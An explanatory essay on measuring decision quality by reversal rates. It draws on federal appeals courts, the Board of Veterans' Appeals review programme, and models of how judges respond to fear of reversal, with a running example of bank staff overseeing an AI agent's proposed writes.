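When circuits disagree about a point of law, the Supreme Court often takes a case from one of them to settle the disagreement. Its ruling also shows whether it agrees with the other circuits. Summers and Newman therefore proposed a "full" reversal rate that includes the other circuits' rulings on that point, which they call shadow decisions. Any circuit whose approach the Supreme Court rejects gets a reversal, even if the Court never reviewed that circuit's own case. For the six terms from 2005 to 2010, adding shadow decisions increased the number of decisions from 397 to 1,069.

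| | Reversal rate in cases heard | Full reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| All circuits | 73.1% | 56.4% |
| First Circuit | 46.2% | 58.0% |
| Third Circuit | 62.5% | 42.6% |
| Sixth Circuit | 79.4% | 66.3% |
| Ninth Circuit | just under 80% | 68.9% |

The First Circuit had the lowest reversal rate by the usual measure but was about average by the full one. In the 2010 term, the Supreme Court heard two of its cases and upheld both, so its reversal rate was zero. With ten shadow decisions included, the rate was 4 out of 12. The Ninth Circuit did badly on both measures, so the Supreme Court's choice of cases doesn't fully explain its poor record.

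The two measures can also show different trends. In the 2011 term, the usual rate fell from its earlier average of 73.1% to 61.6%, while the full rate barely moved, from 56.4% to 57.1%. The justices agreed with the circuits about as often as before, but they heard more of the cases in which they agreed. *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* (Overley, 2026) reports that the justices found fault with circuit rulings less often in the term that ended in 2026. That could be because they agreed with the circuits more often or because they heard more of the cases in which they agreed.

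The full measure has its own selection problem, because the shadow decisions all concern questions that the Supreme Court chose to answer. When circuits disagree, at least one must lose. If they split evenly between two positions, half will count as reversed however good their reasoning is, so the full rate of 48.3% for these disagreements is unsurprising. The comparison between circuits is more informative than the overall rate.

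Summers and Newman defend such comparisons as long as the circuits' cases don't differ demonstrably in kind. But the cases can differ greatly. According to U.S. Courts, the appeal court for Washington, D.C. reversed 36.1% of the decisions it reviewed in the year to September 2025, compared with 7.9% for all the regional courts. It reversed the trial court in 153 of 176 criminal appeals. Without the criminal appeals, its rate would have been about 12%.

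The bank could use a version of the full measure. If a senior reviewer ruled that income from a second job counts, the bank could search its logs for every decision that depended on that question and mark each one right or wrong. This would let it score decisions that nobody had challenged, with little effort. But it would learn nothing about questions that had never reached a reviewer.

### Two overseers and uneven review

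Suppose the bank's reviewers never make a mistake, so that any distortion in the score comes from selection. Two new overseers, Carla and Dev, each decide on 1,000 proposed writes, of which 100 are bad. Carla blocks 20 sound writes and approves 20 bad ones. Dev is laxer, blocking only 5 sound writes but approving 60 bad ones.

A block delays a loan, so the loan officers contest every block, and the bank reviews 80% of them. Nobody complains about approvals, and the bank reviews only 5% of them.

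| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong blocks overturned | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong approvals | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong approvals overturned | 1 | 3 |
| **Total errors** | **40** | **65** |
| **Total overturned** | **17** | **7** |
| Decisions reviewed | 125 | 84 |
| Overturn rate | 13.6% | 8.4% |

Dev makes 25 more errors than Carla, but he has fewer than half as many decisions overturned and a lower overturn rate. The reviewers catch most wrong blocks but few wrong approvals, so the score mainly measures how often an overseer wrongly blocks something. Carla could improve her score by approving more of the writes she is unsure about, even if she made more errors as a result.

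If the bank knows how likely it was to review each decision, it can correct for this. It reviews 80% of blocks, so each overturned block represents 1/0.8 = 1.25 wrong blocks. Each overturned approval represents 1/0.05 = 20 wrong approvals. The estimates are then

Carla: 16/0.8 + 1/0.05 = 20 + 20 = 40

Dev: 4/0.8 + 3/0.05 = 5 + 60 = 65

which are the true numbers of errors. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*. Pollsters do much the same when they give more weight to the answers of groups that seldom respond.

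The estimates are right on average, but a single month's figures could be far off. Carla's 20 wrong approvals each have a 5% chance of review, so the bank has a 36% chance of reviewing none of them. It would then estimate that she made about 20 errors. If it reviewed two of them, it would estimate about 60. The bank would need many months of data, or more reviews of approvals, to compare the two overseers reliably.

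Weighting also requires the probability that each decision is reviewed, which may be unknown. Suppose loan officers contest mostly the blocks they think are wrong, rather than every block, so the bank reviews 95% of Carla's 20 wrong blocks and 50% of her 80 correct ones. It then reviews 59 of her 100 blocks and overturns 19. Dividing 19 by the overall review rate of 0.59 gives an estimate of 32 wrong blocks, when there were only 20. The correct divisor is 0.95, but the bank can't calculate that without knowing how many of the unreviewed blocks were wrong. Researchers who study appeals have the same difficulty, since they can see who appealed but not how likely each losing party was to appeal.

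Weighting can't help if the chance of review is zero. If the bank stopped reviewing approvals, it would overturn none of them and have nothing to multiply. Dev could then approve all 100 bad writes without raising his estimated number of errors above 5. Reviewing a random sample of every kind of decision would avoid both problems, because the bank would set the chances itself and none would be zero.

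### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a test's accuracy. They compare its results with those of a more reliable method, such as a biopsy, but doctors are much more likely to order a biopsy after a positive result than after a negative one. If researchers use only the patients who had biopsies, their estimates are skewed by what is called *verification bias*.

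Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 100 of them have the disease. The test is positive for 60 of the 100 sick people and for 100 of the 900 healthy ones. Doctors then take biopsies from 80% of those who tested positive and 5% of those who tested negative. The biopsies find the disease in 48 people who tested positive and 2 who tested negative. Among the people who had biopsies, the test seems to have detected 48 of 50 cases (96%), but it really detected 60 of 100 (60%). It also seems to have cleared only 40 of 120 healthy people (33%), when it really cleared 800 of 900 (89%).

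The bank would make the same mistake if it used reviewed files to estimate what share of bad writes its overseers catch. Dev blocks 40 of the 100 bad writes, so his true catch rate is 40%. The reviewers would see 32 of the 40 he blocked and 3 of the 60 he approved, and he would appear to catch 32 out of 35, or 91%.

Doctors could, in principle, still take biopsies from the other patients, but sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. Machine learning researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, where a *label* is the known outcome from which a system learns. For example, a bank finds out whether people repay their loans only if it lends to them, and a court finds out whether defendants return for trial only if it releases them beforehand.

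An overseer who blocks an AI agent's action creates the same gap, because the action never happens. If the bank reviewed decisions only after something went wrong, it would find some of the wrong approvals and none of the wrong blocks. This would distort Carla and Dev's scores in the opposite direction, against the overseer who approves more.

Selective labels are especially hard to correct when the person deciding knows something not in the records. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files. A loan officer interviews them and refuses 40 who seem evasive. Of the 60 who get loans, 6 (10%) default. If 16 of the other 40 would also have defaulted, the true rate for the whole group is 22%. A system trained on the bank's records would predict 10% for everyone with such a file. Weighting by what is in the file would not help, because the files are identical.

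Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes if cases are assigned at random to people who differ in strictness. A lenient loan officer will lend to some applicants a strict one would have refused, and their repayments show how often the strict officer's refusals would have been mistakes. Researchers learn nothing this way about applicants whom even the most lenient officer refuses.

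## Does reviewing a random sample make the score sound?

If the bank picks decisions for review at random, neither the loan officers nor the overseers can influence which ones the reviewers see. If the reviewers also never made mistakes, Carla's and Dev's scores would average 4% and 6.5%, their true error rates, so Carla would no longer have the worse score.

Random sampling doesn't make the reviewers more accurate, though. They will still miss mistakes that they and Ben both make, and still overturn correct decisions if the bank's manual is wrong. And a sample the bank can afford may be too small to tell one overseer from another.

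### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Veterans disabled by their military service can claim benefits from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). If the VA refuses, they can appeal to its Board of Veterans' Appeals, and then to an independent court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. For years, about 90 Board judges decided some 50,000 cases a year.

In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme. The Board picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and gave them to a team of full-time staff attorneys. An attorney who found a legal error wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The stated aims were to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

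Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, treated the programme as a *natural experiment*, in which chance sorts cases into groups much as a researcher would. On average, the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have differed only in whether they were reviewed, so any later difference in outcomes would be the effect of review. Across nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court remanded their cases. The estimates were precise enough to show a worthwhile effect if there had been one.

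Comparing reviewed with unreviewed decisions would miss any benefit that reached both. Judges may have written all their drafts more carefully because any draft might be picked, or they may have learned from the memos and avoided the same mistakes later. The study therefore shows that review did little for the drafts the attorneys read, but not that the Board would have done equally well without the programme.

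### Why the reviews changed so little

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board used the same reviews to correct errors and to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress. For more than a decade, the reported rate was between 91% and 95%. Each error an attorney recorded let a judge fix a draft, but it also lowered the Board's score. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, adds that such performance measures affected the agency's funding.

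The attorneys were much more lenient than the court. In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, who co-wrote the study, report that the attorneys found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. Review can improve only the drafts in which reviewers find something wrong. If the attorneys flagged 6% of drafts and the judges corrected every one, the Board would still have issued the other 94% unchanged.

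Because cases were selected at random, the study gives strong evidence that review had little effect, but its explanation of why rests on documents and interviews. David Ames, a co-author, knew the programme from running the review office, but before the study he had already come to suspect that its work did not help veterans. In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further and argue that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. A simpler possibility is that judges ignored some of the memos, which they were free to do.

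In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, complained that the Board was understating its accuracy rate. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits*, the Board was counting faults, such as errors of format, that would not lead the court to reverse or remand a decision. By 2004 the Board had agreed to count only errors that it expected to lead to a reversal or remand. The accuracy rate was then supposed to predict the court's rulings, but it was a poor predictor of them.

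### 94% accurate, 80% sent back

The Board reported an accuracy rate of 94% for 2018. In financial years 2019 to 2022, the court sent back, in whole or in part, over 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed. At a November 2023 hearing, published as *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2024), the chairman asked how the Board's rate could be so high when the court kept catching the same mistakes.

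One reason is that the accuracy rate is an estimate for all decisions, while the court reviews very few of them. Kenneth Arnold, the Board's vice chairman, said that veterans leave more than 92% of decisions unappealed. If they appeal 8% and the court sends back 80% of those, it has found fault with 6.4% of all the Board's decisions, which closely matches an accuracy rate of 94%. But this calculation has the same flaw as the 0.12% figure for the Ninth Circuit, because it treats every decision that nobody appealed as correct. Some veterans had no reason to appeal, since the Board grants at least some relief in about a third of its decisions, but others may have given up.

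Also, a remand doesn't necessarily mean the veteran should have won. About three-quarters of the reasons for remand were that the Board had not explained its decision adequately. Arnold said that 78% of appeals end in a remand that the two sides' lawyers agree to, without a judge of the court ever seeing the case. He compared this to a legal settlement. Court officials told GAO that in these agreements the VA generally acknowledges a mistake or a need for more information. When the court's judges do rule, Arnold said, they uphold about 500 decisions a year and reverse only one or two dozen, though these figures leave out the cases that judges themselves remand.

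It is fairer to compare the attorneys' and the court's verdicts on the same decisions. Ho and Marcus report that the court reversed or remanded about three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free. Veterans also appealed decisions that passed review about as often as unreviewed ones. A clean review was therefore a very weak predictor of whether a decision would hold up in court.

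A larger random sample wouldn't settle how often the Board's judges go wrong, because the court and the Board disagree about what counts as an error. If the court is right about how fully a judge must explain a decision, the attorneys were missing the most common fault, but if the Board is right that this requirement is too subjective, the remand rate exaggerates how often its judges err.

The VA office that makes the first decision on claims has a similar problem. It estimates from a random sample that about 83% of its claims are free of errors. But according to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026), the VA's inspector general finds a higher error rate. The office's reviewers use a limited checklist, while the inspector general's auditors look for any departure from policy or federal law.

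### GAO's criticism and the Board's response

GAO examined the Board's quality reviews again in 2023, and Elizabeth Curda's testimony, *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), describes how they then worked. To respect judges' discretion, the attorneys recorded an error only if they considered it "undebatable" and most of the team and its chief agreed. In the 2022 financial year they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the newer of the Board's two appeal systems. That is an accuracy rate of 91.9%, just short of the Board's target of 92%.

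GAO did not object to the random sampling, but it found serious problems with what the Board did next:

- One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the result. The Board had no written procedure for the calculation.
- The Board had lost the original data for 2019 and 2020. When it reconstructed them from memos and emails, they did not reproduce the rates it had reported.
- It did not track whether judges corrected the errors before veterans received their decisions.
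- It had not properly analysed why the court sent so many cases back.
- It did not study whether its judges decided similar cases consistently.

The Board agreed in principle that it should write down its procedures, track corrections and study the causes of errors and remands. It refused to study consistency, arguing that judges must be independent and that forcing them to agree would be improper. GAO replied that it wanted to find misunderstandings of the law, not force anyone to agree.

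In its written comments, the Board also argued against judging individuals by their record in court. It said the number of remands and reversals doesn't necessarily reflect a judge's legal skill or performance, because the law may have changed since the decision and the agreed remands often have no bearing on the decision's quality. The Board does consider the court's rulings when it evaluates judges, but said that decisions the court upheld should count too.

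The Board has since changed some of this. According to GAO's page on *VA Disability Benefits*, in December 2024 it adopted a written procedure under which a second official certifies the figures. It also gave the accuracy rate the more modest name "quality assurance rate". It now asks judges whether they will correct the errors found in their drafts, and reports that most say yes. This is an improvement, but a judge's answer doesn't prove that the judge corrected the error well, or that the correction would satisfy the court. As of the latest update, in 2025, the recommendations on causes and consistency were still open.

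Congress may force further changes. A bill introduced in June 2025 would require the Board to track each judge's errors and, as far as practicable, correct them before issuing decisions, according to Congress Docket's summary. The *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025*, which a House committee approved in May 2026, would require the Board to report what causes remands.

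The Board has raised its attorneys' production quotas. In a survey commissioned by their union, 97% said that the new quotas made errors more likely. Just over 300 of roughly 1,000 attorneys responded, according to Action Network's campaign page, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. A VA spokesperson told NOTUS that the department's internal accuracy figures were rising. Errors and measured accuracy could both be rising if reviewers don't count the kind of errors that the quotas cause.

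### How many decisions a comparison needs

Even with perfect reviewers and the right standard, an overseer's score depends partly on luck. Suppose one overseer's true overturn rate is 5% and another's is 10%. To find out whether the rates differ, the bank must first choose how often it is willing to be wrong.

The usual choice is 95% confidence and 80% power. *95% confidence* means that if the two overseers really had the same rate, the bank would have only a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that they differed. *80% power* means that if their rates really were 5% and 10%, the bank would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

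If *x* and *y* are the two rates and *m* is their average, the number of reviewed decisions needed for each overseer is approximately

*n* = [1.96 · √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.842 · √(*x*(1 − *x*) + *y*(1 − *y*))]² / (*x* − *y*)²

The 1.96 comes from the choice of 95% confidence and the 0.842 from the choice of 80% power. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the average is 0.075 and

*n* = (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.05² ≈ 435

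A bank that reviewed a random 5% of each overseer's 1,000 monthly decisions would have 50 reviews a month for each, so it would need almost nine months to collect enough. The number of reviews needed rises steeply as the difference between overturn rates shrinks. Telling an overturn rate of 5% from one of 20% takes 76 reviewed decisions per overseer, but telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,200.

Reviewers' mistakes bring overseers' scores closer together, which makes differences between overseers harder to detect. With reviewers as fallible as Ana's, overseers with true error rates of 5% and 10% score 6.8% and 9.6%. The bank would then need about 1,500 reviewed decisions per overseer to tell these two apart, which would take two and a half years.

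A perfect record can also mislead. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second AI model rechecked 40 verdicts and agreed with all of them. The true disagreement rate could still have been as high as about 7%, because at that rate there is roughly a 5% chance of seeing no disagreements in 40 verdicts. The study adds that two models may make the same errors, which their agreement can't reveal.

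Ranking many people is harder than comparing two. Suppose the bank reviews 50 decisions by each of 20 overseers, all with a true overturn rate of 10%. On average, two will score 4% or less and one will score 18% or more. If the bank praised the first two and retrained the third, it would be responding only to chance, and different overseers would probably be at the top and bottom next month.

The Board's sample was large enough to measure the Board as a whole, but too small to score individual judges reliably. In 2023 its attorneys were reviewing about 300 drafts a month, split between the old and new appeal systems, and the Board put the margin of error for a full year at about 1.5 percentage points. Reviewing 5% of 50,000 decisions a year gives 2,500 reviews, or about 28 for each of 90 judges. At that pace it would take more than 15 years to collect 435 reviews of one judge's work. After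 one year, a judge with a true overturn rate of 10% would have about a one-in-three chance of scoring as well as or better than a judge with a true rate of 5%.

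## What does theory predict people will do when reversals count against them?

So far, the bank's overseers have decided each case as they thought best, regardless of the effect on their scores. But they may decide differently if overturns affect their pay or reputation. Economists and political scientists have modeled how judges would respond to being overturned. Their predictions conflict, mostly because the models make different assumptions about what judges want and what the higher court knows.

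### A rule for when to conform

Suppose a new overseer, Eva, has to approve or block a write that counts an applicant's income from a second job. She thinks that approving it is right with probability *p*, and she expects a reviewer to favour approval with probability *m*. Reviewers check a share *vA* of approvals and a share *vB* of blocks. Eva values being right at 1 point, and an overturn costs her λ (lambda) points, so λ measures her reversal aversion. On average, her two options are worth

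approve: *p* − λ · *vA* · (1 − *m*)

block: (1 − *p*) − λ · *vB* · *m*

Subtracting the second from the first shows that she does better to approve if

2*p* − 1 + λ[*vB* · *m* − *vA* · (1 − *m*)] > 0

Say Eva is 80% sure that approving is right, but sees only a 30% chance that a reviewer will agree, because the bank's manual excludes income from second jobs. If reviewers check every decision, the left-hand side is 0.6 − 0.4λ. When λ exceeds 1.5, this is negative and Eva blocks the write. Her strategic conformity cuts her chance of being overturned from 70% to 30%, but raises her chance of being wrong from 20% to 80%.

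A λ above 1.5 means Eva minds an overturn more than 1.5 times as much as a mistake. That could easily be true if overturns affect her bonus and most mistakes go unnoticed.

Reviewing fewer decisions might not reduce the pressure on Eva to conform. If reviewers checked only 5% of approvals and 5% of blocks, λ would have to exceed 30 before she conformed. But each overturn affects her score more when fewer decisions are reviewed. One overturn adds 0.1 percentage points to her rate if the bank has reviewed 1,000 of her decisions, and 2 points if it has reviewed 50. Her λ might therefore also be 20 times higher, which would cancel the effect of the rarer reviews.

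The rule also assumes that Eva cares whether her own decision was right. If she cared only about what finally happened to the write, she would conform even more readily. If review were certain, the reviewer's answer would prevail whatever she did, so any λ above zero would be enough to make her conform to avoid being overturned.

### When fear of reversal does no harm

Eva's dilemma comes from the gap between *p* and *m*. If she expected reviewers to find the right answer every time, *m* would equal *p*. With the same chance of review, *v*, for approvals and blocks, the rule would become

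(2*p* − 1)(1 + λ*v*) > 0

This holds whenever *p* is above one half, so Eva would always choose the option she thought more likely to be right. The penalty would only give her a stronger reason to find out which option that was.

Reviewers don't have to be perfect for this to work. If they reach the right answer with probability *r*, whichever answer that is, the rule becomes

(2*p* − 1)[1 + λ*v*(2*r* − 1)] > 0

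and Eva still follows her own view as long as reviewers do better than a coin toss. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, she would expect a 74% chance of agreement. Mistakes that she can't predict give her no reason to change her decision, but the ones caused by the manual do. Uneven review can distort her choice too. If the bank checks 80% of blocks and 5% of approvals, then even with perfect reviewers she will approve a write that she thinks is 70% likely to be bad once λ passes about 2.

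Sometimes an organisation wants conformity. Shavell's 2006 model includes adjudicators who would otherwise stray from what is best for society, as an overseer might by approving too much to please loan officers. The threat of an appeal deters them, and if they can predict which decisions would lead to appeals, nobody has to appeal. The organisation would then get good decisions without the expense of hearing appeals, but reversal rates would be less informative, because adjudicators with bad inclinations would avoid reversals too.

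Forecasting offers some evidence that people can be scored against other people's answers without harm. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts on questions that nobody can settle, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent. The method divides forecasters with good records into separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other group to look for the truth have a good reason to look for it themselves.

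In an experiment on questions that did have answers, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as forecasters scored on real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group scored neither way. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that the first group had to predict the answers of "superforecasters", who were recruited separately for their skill. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work when people have good reason to trust the group they are scored against. Eva has no such reason, because her reviewers follow a mistaken manual.

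Karger and colleagues also describe how the method could fail. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all research carefully and answer 500 million, search quickly and answer 100 million, or do nothing and answer zero. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. If they know that at least one of them always does the research, and that careful research leads everyone to the same number, only the careful answer remains stable. Overseers and reviewers at the bank could likewise all accept whatever the AI agent proposed. They would then always agree, and every overseer would have an overturn rate of zero.

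Forecasters may also ignore what they alone know. Eva would be tempted to do this if she had phoned the second employer but expected the reviewer to see only the payslips. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a particular fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. The bank could more simply have Eva record the call in the file.

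### Following precedent or defying it

Judges can often see how other courts have decided similar cases. In *Stampede to Judgment*, Daughety and Reinganum (1999) model appeal courts that see one another's rulings and each have some private information about how the supreme court would interpret a law. In the model, later courts rely more and more on earlier rulings and less on their own information, which is called *herding*.

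In a simplified example, each court's private information is right 70% of the time, and the first two courts both uphold a law. The third court has information that the law is invalid, but the first two presumably had information that it was valid, so upholding it is still 70% likely to be right. The third court will therefore uphold the law regardless of its own information, and the fourth court learns nothing from its ruling. The fourth court and every later one are then in the same position as the third. There is a 9% chance that the first two courts were both wrong, in which case every later court will be wrong too.

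Daughety and Reinganum cite a law whose basic provision six circuits had upheld before the Supreme Court struck it down. They point out that such mistakes may never be corrected, because higher courts rarely review questions on which lower courts agree. Until the Supreme Court ruled, none of the six would have had a reversal on that question.

Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, makes the opposite prediction, that judges will contradict earlier decisions too often. The model works as follows:

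1. Earlier decisions in similar cases favour one side. They do not bind the judge, but they are right with probability *q*, which is more than 50%.
2. The evidence and arguments give the judge a private signal of the right answer. The signal is correct with probability *t*, which represents the judge's ability and can be anything from 50% to 100%. Only the judge knows *t*.
3. The judge rules. The loser appeals if the chance that the ruling was wrong, as far as the loser can tell, justifies the cost.
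4. If there is an appeal, the higher court always finds the right answer and reverses a wrong ruling.
5. An evaluator, such as a committee that promotes judges, estimates the judge's ability from the ruling and the result of any appeal. Without an appeal, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the ruling was right.

The judge cares only about the evaluator's estimate.

A judge who wants to be right and whose rulings are final should contradict precedent only if the private signal points the other way and is more reliable than precedent (*t* > *q*). Able judges will therefore contradict precedent more often than less able ones. Evaluators know this and think better of judges who contradict precedent, which tempts less able judges to do so too.

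Fear of reversal discourages less able judges from contradicting precedent. Losing parties appeal such rulings more often, so a judge with an unreliable signal would often have mistakes exposed. Following precedent is safer because it leads to fewer appeals, which give the evaluator fewer chances to learn of a mistake. Judges in Levy's model dislike reversals because a reversal makes them look less able, so Levy doesn't have to assume the dislike separately.

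This restraint is only partial, because judges whose ability exceeds 62.5% will contradict any precedent, however strong, whenever their signal does. (The exact figure assumes that all levels of ability are equally common.) Suppose precedent is right 95% of the time and the judge's signal 70% of the time. When the two conflict, precedent is still 89% likely to be right, but the judge will rule against it.

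The two models differ in what judges want. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, courts try to decide as the supreme court would, so they learn from one another and eventually rely on one another too much. In Levy's model, judges want to look able, and agreeing with everyone else does little to show ability. Overseers might therefore copy colleagues too readily if they want to be right, or contradict them too readily if they want a promotion.

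In Levy's model, better-informed evaluators lead to worse decisions. If the evaluators were senior judges who could tell whether every ruling was right, following precedent would no longer hide a judge's mistakes. Less able judges would then have less reason to follow it, and would contradict it more often. Levy considers only the quality of current decisions, and leaves open whether such evaluators would promote better judges. An organisation might well accept some showing off in return for knowing who its best overseers were.

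The model also predicts, surprisingly, that judges will contradict precedent more often if the higher court sometimes wrongly reverses rulings that contradict precedent. Evaluators know that the higher court is biased, so they no longer treat a reversal as strong evidence of a mistake, and judges have less to fear from one. This effect depends on evaluators allowing for the bias. If the bank simply counts overturns, a false reversal harms Eva as much as a deserved one, and she will conform.

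### Favouring the side that would fight harder

Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, shows that fear of reversal can bias the rulings of judges who favour neither side and agree with the appeal court about the law. In the model, the loser chooses how hard to look for a mistake in the ruling, and the appeal court normally reverses only if the loser finds one. The court never reverses a correct ruling, but litigants with more resources find more of the judge's mistakes.

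Suppose a case is evenly balanced, so either ruling has a 50% chance of being wrong. The stronger side will find the mistake in a wrong ruling against it 45% of the time, while the weaker side will do so only 25% of the time. Ruling against the stronger side therefore leads to a reversal about 23% of the time, compared with 12.5% for ruling against the weaker side. A judge who dislikes reversals enough will rule for the stronger side.

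A judge who cares more about the right outcome than about avoiding a reversal will do the opposite, ruling against the stronger side in close cases and relying on that side to find any error. A reversal hurts this judge's pride but also corrects the mistake. The bias disappears only if the judge cares equally about avoiding a reversal and reaching the right outcome.

The bias matters only when the judge is quite unsure. Using the litigants' costs from one of Hübert's examples, if a reversal hurts the judge three times as much as a right outcome benefits them, the judge would need to be 54% sure that the weaker side is right before ruling for it. But many decisions that reach a court or an overseer are close. Eva could lower her overturn rate by giving the benefit of the doubt to loan officers who always contest a block but not to those who never do.

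Hübert contrasts this with an earlier model by Charles Cameron and Lewis Kornhauser, in which judges don't mind being reversed at all and appeals greatly reduce errors. That assumption may be realistic for some judges, but an organisation that scores people by their overturn rates is trying to make them mind being reversed.

### Reversing without checking the facts

Reviewers who are short of time may overturn a decision because it looks suspicious. In *Reviewing Fast or Slow*, Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni (2025) model a higher court that can choose between a *full review*, which takes effort but reveals the facts of the case, and a *summary reversal*, which takes no effort but doesn't reveal them. The higher court doesn't know whether the lower court shares its view of the law.

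In police search cases, the higher court would allow the less intrusive searches and forbid the most intrusive, and it expects most searches to be acceptable. Some lower courts would forbid the same searches, but others would forbid more. A ruling against the police therefore looks suspicious to the higher court, which may reverse it without examining the case further.

This threat makes the stricter lower courts rule as the higher court would more often. But it also leads lower courts that already agree with the higher court to allow some searches that both would consider illegal, because the higher court might reverse a correct ruling against the police without learning the facts. Hirsch and colleagues call this *pandering*. It can't happen if the higher court always learns the facts before reversing, because lower courts that agree with it then know that it won't reverse a correct ruling.

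On average, lower courts still make better decisions when the higher court can use summary reversals, because the stricter courts improve by more than the others get worse. But the higher court can still be worse off, because the lower courts' rulings now reveal more about the facts and a full review therefore adds less. This loss can outweigh the gain from better lower-court decisions if full reviews take little effort, the higher court's own views are fairly moderate and some lower courts are much stricter. If full reviews take enough effort, the higher court is better off with summary reversals.

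Increasing the penalty for reversals can reduce or increase pandering. It makes the stricter courts comply more, so the higher court needs fewer summary reversals and pandering falls. But it also makes the courts that agree with the higher court more afraid of being reversed, so they pander more. In one of the paper's examples, pandering first rises and then falls as the penalty grows.

The higher court could reduce pandering by promising to use summary reversal less, but it would be tempted to break the promise whenever a suspicious ruling arrived. A firm rule would work better. The bank, for example, could require reviewers to read the whole file before overturning a decision, although they would then have time to review fewer decisions.

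### Working harder or relying on the reviewer

Scoring people by their overturn rates might make them more careful. Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, examine when appeals make trial judges work harder. The judges in their model dislike both effort and reversals, and they care whether the final outcome is right. Disliking reversals always makes them work harder, because careful judges are reversed less often. Caring about the outcome can have the opposite effect, since a judge can leave mistakes for the appeal court to correct.

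Whether it does so depends largely on how much the judge's work helps the appeal court. In the paper's planned experiment, effort raises the judge's accuracy from 50% to 70%, and half of all cases go to appeal, where the appeal court's answer replaces the judge's.

| | Right outcome without effort | Right outcome with effort | Gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
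| Appeal court is right 70% of the time, whatever the judge does | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Judge's effort raises the appeal court's accuracy from 70% to 90% | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

Appeals halve the value of the judge's work if the appeal court gains nothing from it, but leave that value unchanged if the appeal court gains as much as the judge does. Fear of reversal then gives the judge another reason to make the effort, which lowers the chance of a reversal from 25% to 21% in the second row and to 17% in the third.

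Chopard, Fain and Roussey (2017) are less optimistic. They argue that appeals don't always make decisions more accurate, partly because appeals affect how hard trial judges work. According to Feess and Sarel, an earlier version of that paper found that judges who care more about outcomes than about their reputation always work less when there are appeals. That version assumed that nobody appeals against a correct decision and that the trial judge's work doesn't help the appeal court.

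Hübert's model leads to a similar result for different reasons. If the judge's research is reliable enough, the prospect of an appeal increases effort when the penalty for a reversal outweighs the value the judge places on a right outcome. It reduces effort when the penalty is smaller, because the judge then relies on the loser to find mistakes. A heavy penalty would therefore make judges work harder in this model, but it also makes them favour the stronger side.

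The published version of Feess and Sarel's work, *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* (2018), includes a laboratory experiment. Participants acting as judges made more effort when reversals counted against them and when their effort made the appeal court more accurate. Concern for others also increased effort. The experiment supports the model's account of what motivates effort, but it can't show how strong each motive is in a real court.

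Feess and Sarel expect trial judges to make less effort in civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, where appeal courts reconsider the whole case. Appeal courts in common-law countries, such as the United States, rely more on the facts the trial court gathered. By the same reasoning, Eva would have more reason to investigate the second job carefully if reviewers used her notes than if they started again from the payslips. But reviewers who relied on her notes would also be more likely to repeat her mistakes.

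## Do judges decide cases so as to avoid reversal?

Most of the models in the previous section assume that judges dislike reversals, and several predict that judges will sometimes rule against their own view of a case to avoid one. Lower courts usually rule as the courts above them would, but judges who never thought about reversal might do the same, so agreement alone doesn't show that judges fear reversal.

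### Why agreement doesn't reveal a motive

Suppose Eva and the senior reviewers agree on 95% of the writes they both examine. She may be protecting her score, or she may happen to see loan applications the way the reviewers do. She may think it is her duty to apply the bank's policy even when she thinks the policy is wrong. Or she and the reviewers may all be looking for the right answer and usually finding it. Her overturn rate is 5% in every case. But if the bank stopped counting overturns, her decisions would change only if she had been protecting her score.

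In *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance*, Klein and Hume (2003) sort the possible reasons for judges' compliance in much the same way. They add that a judge who defies a higher court may lose the respect of colleagues and lawyers. Judges may fear reversal because it could hurt their reputation and chances of promotion, they write, or because it could defeat the policy they wanted, since the Supreme Court can turn a rule they dislike into national law.

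Judges give conflicting accounts of whether reversal matters to them. In a 1981 survey, federal appeals judges said they didn't care much about reversals and ranked the Supreme Court's likely response low among their influences. Other judges and observers have said that judges do mind. Judges' own answers may be unreliable, because admitting that they fear reversal could mean admitting that they sometimes rule against their own reading of the law.

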